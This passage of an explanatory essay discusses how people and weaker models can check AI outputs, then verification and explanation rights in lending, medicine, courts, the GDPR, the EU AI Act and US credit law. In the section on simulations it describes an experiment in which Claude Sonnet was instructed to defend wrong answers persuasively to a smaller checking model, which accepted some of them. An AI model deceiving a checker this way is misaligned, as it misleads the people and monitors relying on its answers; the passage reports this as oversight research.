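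The structure of a task can supply q, as it does for the schedule and the matrices, but nothing comparable supplies c. The value of c has to hold for every answer the model might give, including accurate answers worded to confuse the person, so an average success rate in an experiment would not establish it. In the fact-checking experiment, people were 74% accurate on average but only 35% accurate on the claims that ChatGPT got wrong. They were judging freely, and following a prescribed check should be more robust, but the result is still a reason not to treat reliability as a fixed property of a person.

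Smaller checks may not be easier for people. Zhang and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges caught some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Comparing two times in a timetable is simple, but judging whether one paragraph of a legal argument follows from another may be no easier in isolation, and the reader may need the rest of the argument.

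### Simulations without people

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second language model took the person's place. The first model answered a question and defended its answer, and the second could challenge, accept or reject it. The researchers then compared the answers that the second model accepted and the first had never changed with all the others. If the questioning works, the accepted, unchanged answers should be more accurate.

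They used the 198 hard science questions in GPQA Diamond and 513 multiple-choice questions from the even harder Humanity's Last Exam. The table shows how often the second model accepted the first model's original answer unchanged, depending on whether that answer was right. The last column is the difference in accuracy between the two groups, in percentage points.

| Questions | Answering model and checking model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Accuracy difference |
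|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 15% | 67% | +42.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini | 4% | 54% | +34.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Flash-Lite | 3 of 8 | 57% | +6.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 | 32% | 25% | −7.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% | 74% | +27.9 |

On the science questions, Haiku's acceptance was a strong sign that Sonnet's answer was right. On the harder exam, Haiku accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. This reversal comes from a single pair of models, and its margin of error just includes zero, so Haiku's acceptance may be unrelated to whether the answer was right. Even then, it would be useless as a guide on these questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a checker without the knowledge to test a difficult claim may challenge only the parts it partly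 understands. GPT-5.5's checker, a much stronger model than Haiku, still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones on the same exam.

In another test on the science questions, the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer. Haiku accepted 6.1% of these defences. When the researchers also told Sonnet to stay convincing and informed it that the checker was a smaller model, Haiku accepted 9.1%, but the difference could be due to chance. These rates apply only to the two kinds of deception the researchers tried.

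The simulations didn't follow the protocol that the theorems cover, because the checking model chose its own challenges and decided for itself when to accept. They also involved no people, so they don't measure how reliably a person would carry out a check. Zhang and colleagues propose an experiment to measure that. One group would review a claim all at once, a second would make small checks on evidence laid out in advance, and a third would make the same checks but ask the model for the evidence as they went. All three groups would have the same tools and time, so the results would show whether any benefit came from the smaller checks or from the conversation with the model.

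## Medical, credit and court decisions

A matrix product is already right or wrong when someone checks it, but a loan refusal rests partly on a forecast that the applicant would default, which nobody can test when the bank decides. Nobody can test it later either, because she never takes out the loan. She can still check many of the other grounds for the decision.

### One loan refusal

Suppose the bank uses the invented points table from the discussion of transparent models. The applicant missed a payment in the past year (2 points), owes 18,000 on an income of 40,000, which is over the 40% limit (1 point), started her job eight months ago (1 point) and joined the bank six years ago (−1 point). Her total is 3, which means a 50% risk of default. The bank refuses anyone whose risk is above 30%, so it refuses her.

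| Part of the decision | What the bank relied on | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Her debts, income, job, payments and years as a customer | Compare them with payslips, statements and her credit file |
| Arithmetic | 2 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 3, so the risk is 50% | Redo it |
| Rule | Refuse anyone above 30% | Read the bank's policy |
| Forecast | Half of the people with 3 points default | Follow many loans for years |
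| Fairness | It is acceptable to refuse people on these grounds | Argue about it, with figures for different groups |

If the records are reliable, the applicant can check the facts, the arithmetic and the rule now. Suppose the 18,000 in debts includes a loan of 3,000 that she has already paid off. Her real debts are then 37.5% of her income, which makes her total 2 and her risk 27%. Under its own rule, the bank should approve the loan. She can win this argument without showing that she will repay. If the bank used a neural network, she couldn't redo the arithmetic, but a cryptographic proof could show her that the audited network had produced her score from the figures in her file.

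A single loan barely tests the 27% figure, because repayment and default are both quite likely at that risk. If the figure is right, 100 such loans will usually produce between 18 and 36 defaults, and 1,000 between about 240 and 300. A bank therefore needs hundreds of loans to tell a 27% risk from a 32% risk. If the loans run for three years, the results also describe applicants from at least three years ago.

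The bank has a worse problem with applicants who score 3. It refuses all of them, so it collects no evidence about whether half would default. If only 20% would, the bank would keep turning away good customers without learning of its mistake. It could measure the default rate by lending to a few of them at random, say one in fifty, and accepting the losses.

A forecast can pass every test without settling whether decisions based on it are fair. Suppose a bank sorts two groups of 1,000 applicants each into a low-risk band, where 10% would default, and a high-risk band, where 50% would. These rates are equally accurate for both groups, but the high-risk band contains 200 people from group A and 500 from group B. If the bank refuses everyone in that band, it turns away 100 of the 820 people in group A who would have repaid (12%) and 250 of the 700 in group B (36%). Outcome data can help the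 bank estimate this gap, but no certificate can settle whether it should accept the gap, use a different threshold or lend more to group B, which is a matter of judgment.

### Accuracy or explanation in medicine

Doctors often act on statistical evidence without knowing why a treatment works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that nobody is sure why lithium stabilises mood. He argued that medical theories about causes are often incomplete or wrong. A model with well-tested accuracy may therefore deserve more confidence than one with a plausible explanation.

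In *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) came to a similar view by examining the weaknesses of explanation methods. A heat map may highlight part of a lung on an X-ray without showing what the model responded to there. The doctor has to guess, and she may assume that the model responded to what she would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend thorough validation, including at hospitals other than the one that supplied the training data. They accept that explanations can help developers find faults, but doubt that current methods can justify a decision about one patient.

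The best argument for checkable reasoning is that a model can make accurate predictions from a pattern that would be dangerous to act on. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. One of the systems learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern in the records was real, because hospitals gave asthmatic patients intensive care, which saved many of them. But if a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld the care that kept those patients alive. The most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody had noticed. Caruana and colleagues later built a transparent model in which a doctor could see the effect of asthma and remove it.

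This example is a serious objection to relying on accuracy on old records, since the network could predict those deaths correctly and still be unsafe. It is a weaker objection to London's position if validation means testing what happens when doctors act on the model. A trial that randomly assigned patients to care with or without the model could expose the harm, but it would take months and some patients might die in it. A doctor can read a graph of the model's asthma effect in a minute. A hospital therefore has good reason to inspect the model first, and to run the trial anyway because the doctor may miss some dangerous patterns.

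A patient may also need reasons that concern her own priorities. Suppose a model recommends surgery because it improves five-year survival, but she cares more about being able to walk next year. The recommendation can be wrong for her even if the prediction is accurate. She needs to know which outcome the recommendation is meant to improve, but she can learn that without an account of the network's internals.

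### Clinicians and a biased model

An explanation should at least help a doctor notice when a model has a crude fault. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this in a randomised experiment with 457 hospital clinicians in the United States. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

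The clinicians also saw predictions, for some patients from a standard model and for others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased, for example to favour pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians saw heat maps with the predictions. A biased model's heat map could highlight parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease. Without a model's help, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time.

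| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 |

The heat maps recovered about two of the eleven points that clinicians lost with the biased model, a gain that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for a benefit of up to about seven points, but even that would leave clinicians worse off than with no model. This is good evidence against relying on heat maps to protect patients from a biased model, but weaker evidence about other explanations, such as a plain statement that the model had given great weight to the patient's age. The clinicians also worked from written cases and could not examine real patients.

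A hospital could have found this bias without any explanation by comparing the model's errors in patients over and under 80. Fok and Weld's collection of experiments gives little reason to expect more from explanations of single cases in these fields. Its six tasks on lending, pretrial detention, reoffending and sepsis are all among the failures.

### Tying clinical statements to sources

A doctor can verify more when the machine's output consists of factual statements instead of a forecast. Hospitals have begun to use language models to draft summaries of patients' records, and a doctor can check a statement such as "she started warfarin on Tuesday" against the record.

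*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that splits a summary of a patient's hospital stay into single statements, searches the patient's record for relevant passages, and has a language model judge whether they support each statement. The researchers tested it on summaries for 100 patients, which contained 13,290 statements. About 93% of its verdicts matched the standard that clinicians had agreed on. Individual clinicians agreed with one another at most 88.5% of the time, so the system was about as consistent with the standard as one could expect.

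At that rate, a summary of 40 statements would still get about three wrong verdicts. The doctor can read the passages for any statement that matters, which takes much less time than reading the whole record. But if the record itself is wrong, a false statement will pass. Omissions are harder to catch, because a summary that leaves out a penicillin allergy can consist entirely of supported statements.

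Citations in answers to general medical questions are less dependable. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, a tool that breaks each answer into statements and checks them against the web pages the model cited. Depending on the model, the cited pages didn't fully support between 50% and 90% of answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements lacked support. These percentages are approximate, since SourceCheckup agreed with a consensus of doctors 88% of the time. They also describe models that are about two years old.

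An unsupported statement may still be true, so it makes sense to treat it like a failed certificate and look for other evidence. The figures show that a citation alone is a poor reason to believe a medical claim, so a doctor or a program has to open the source and check that it supports the claim.

Checking sources can't settle a diagnosis that depends on judgment, or a forecast that a patient will survive an operation. Medicine has more outcomes to check these against than banking does, since a biopsy may confirm a tumour within days and a trial can compare patients treated with and without a model's advice. Treatment still complicates comparing predictions with outcomes, as the asthma example shows. If a model warns of a heart attack and the patient takes a drug that prevents it, the correct warning looks like a false alarm.

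### Forecasts in court

When a judge detains a defendant before trial, the court can't observe most of what would show whether detention was necessary, much as a bank that refuses a loan can't observe whether the applicant would have repaid it. A court can't ethically release a random sample of the people it considers dangerous, but it may be able to learn something from differences between judges. If cases are assigned more or less at random, some of the defendants whom a lenient judge releases will resemble those whom a strict judge detains. Their later records are a partial test of the forecast that such defendants are dangerous, though they provide no test for defendants whom every judge would detain.

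The recorded outcome is also a poor measure of what the judge wants to know. A tool may predict arrests accurately and still be wrong about crime, because police don't detect every offence and may patrol some neighbourhoods more than others. More arrest data would improve the arrest predictions without correcting this error.

A defendant's lawyer can check the facts behind a score and, if the model is transparent, how it combined them. Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with three simple rules suggests that courts may lose little accuracy by using a model that a lawyer can read. If the lawyer saw that such a model raised a defendant's score for being young, she could argue that the court should not hold his youth against him, even if young defendants are arrested more often. A post-hoc explanation of a secret model would help her much less, because she would first have to show that it accurately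 described how the model worked.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed the case of a man whose judge had seen his COMPAS score before sentencing him. His lawyers couldn't find out how the company that made COMPAS calculated the score. The court allowed judges to consider such scores, but not as the deciding factor, and required written warnings about the tool's limits. It reasoned in part that Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records that went into his score. He could therefore dispute errors in that information, but not how the company weighted it.

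### Reasons, facts and appeals in Europe

Loomis could check the facts to some extent, had little access to the reasons, and could argue against the result. Laws on automated decisions also treat these separately, and a person may have one without the others.

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions.

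In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what the agency had to tell her. According to the court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. The court suggested telling her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. It also held that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because that is neither concise nor intelligible. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the information to a court or regulator, which decides how much she may see.

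The words "actually applied" mean that the explanation must be faithful. A company that gave her a sensible but invented reason would break the rule even if the refusal was justified. The court's suggestion about changed data describes a counterfactual explanation. In the loan example, this would be "the bank would have approved the loan if your debts had been 16,000 or less". She could compare that with her own records and discover the error of 3,000. The ruling does not require the company to show that its forecast was accurate.

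The GDPR also lets people see the personal data a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. For significant decisions made entirely by machine, they can usually give their view, contest the result and ask for a person to intervene, as *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)* notes. In that case, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, so an agency can't avoid these duties just because the lender sends the refusal.

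BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from a federation of European consumer groups, explains how the three rights are connected. It cites the legal scholar Margot Kaminski, who observed that people need to see errors before they can use a right to correction, and need to see which factors a company used before they can enforce a right against discrimination. A right to explanation doesn't depend on the other rights in the same way, since a person can receive a clear account of a refusal and have no good grounds for contesting it.

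#### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation for people harmed by a decision that an organisation bases on certain high-risk systems. They can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, according to AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. The right covers most of the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including creditworthiness checks and law enforcement. It doesn't cover a diagnostic tool that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, since such tools fall under a different annex.

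Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. *Right to explanation* concludes that the GDPR leaves Article 86 limited scope. It may matter most when a person makes the final decision with a machine's advice, because the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may then not apply. For example, a loan officer might read a score, weigh it seriously and refuse the loan.

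It is unclear when the right to explanation began. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, and FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that amendments published in July left that date in place. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the same date for the right to explanation. But the amending regulation, on EUR-Lex, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, along with their main requirements, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 was not postponed, but it covers only high-risk systems. An applicant refused by a bank could argue that the right already exists, and the bank could reply that no system yet counts as high-risk for this purpose.

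The amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the relevant date only if the design later changes significantly. On a literal reading, a bank could keep using an unchanged credit model from 2026 well after December 2027 without Article 86 applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

BEUC wants the explanation to help people discover whether a company used biased data, failed to validate the system or lacked proper human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator under Article 85. That would be more useful to many applicants than a list of factors, because evidence of poor validation bears directly on whether the forecast can be trusted. It also goes further than Article 86, which mentions only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. BEUC is asking the EU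 for guidelines that adopt its reading.

### Credit refusals in the United States

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before the current generation of AI. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, the reasons must be specific and must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" (quoted in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, *CFPB Calls for Increased Specificity and Accuracy on Reasons for Credit Denials*, 2023). These rules also require faithfulness, but more narrowly than in Europe. A lender must name the main factors, but under Regulation B's official commentary it need not describe how or why they counted against the applicant.

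The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, gave specific advice about AI in two circulars. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not pick reasons from the agency's sample form if those reasons don't accurately reflect the decision. The CFPB withdrew both in May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) described guidance as generally non-binding and said that the agency was also cutting back enforcement.

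The agency withdrew its interpretation, but the legal duty remains, and courts and other regulators can still enforce it. The column *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices* (Liput, 2026) attributes similar advice to a "Circular 2026-03" of May 2026, but that number may be a mistake for the withdrawn 2022-03. Lenders still have reason to follow the advice, because the regulation requires them to give accurate reasons whatever kind of model they use.

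The applicant in the loan example might receive a notice that lists a missed payment, high debts relative to her income and a short time in her job. The bank does not have to tell her that she was only 2,000 over the debt limit. If the bank used a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, lets her get a free copy and dispute the 3,000 loan she has already repaid. She can then apply again, but the bank has no general duty to have a person reconsider its decision.

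| Right | GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act | US credit law |
|---|---|---|---|
| To reasons | How her data led to an automated decision | The system's role and the decision's main elements | The main specific reasons for refusal |
| To check the facts | See her data and have errors corrected | None of its own | See her credit report and dispute errors |
| To contest | Human review of a decision made entirely by machine | A complaint to a regulator, under Article 85 | A lawsuit if the lender broke the law |

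None of these rights lets a single applicant test whether the forecast is accurate or the rule is fair, because both tests need records of many people. In the example of the two groups, a refused member of group B would see accurate reasons and correct facts, but she could not tell that the bank refused people who would have repaid three times as often in her group as in the other group. A regulator with the bank's records could estimate this difference.

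In April 2026 the CFPB finalised an amendment to Regulation B that ended its use of disparate impact, the statistical analysis of whether a lender's practices disadvantage some groups, even unintentionally, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026). The amendment, which took effect on 21 July, also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* explains. None of these changes concerns the duty to give reasons, so applicants will still receive explanations. But the agency has given up a way of finding unfair patterns that no single explanation would reveal.

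The National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations challenged the amendment in federal court on 29 October 2026, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*.
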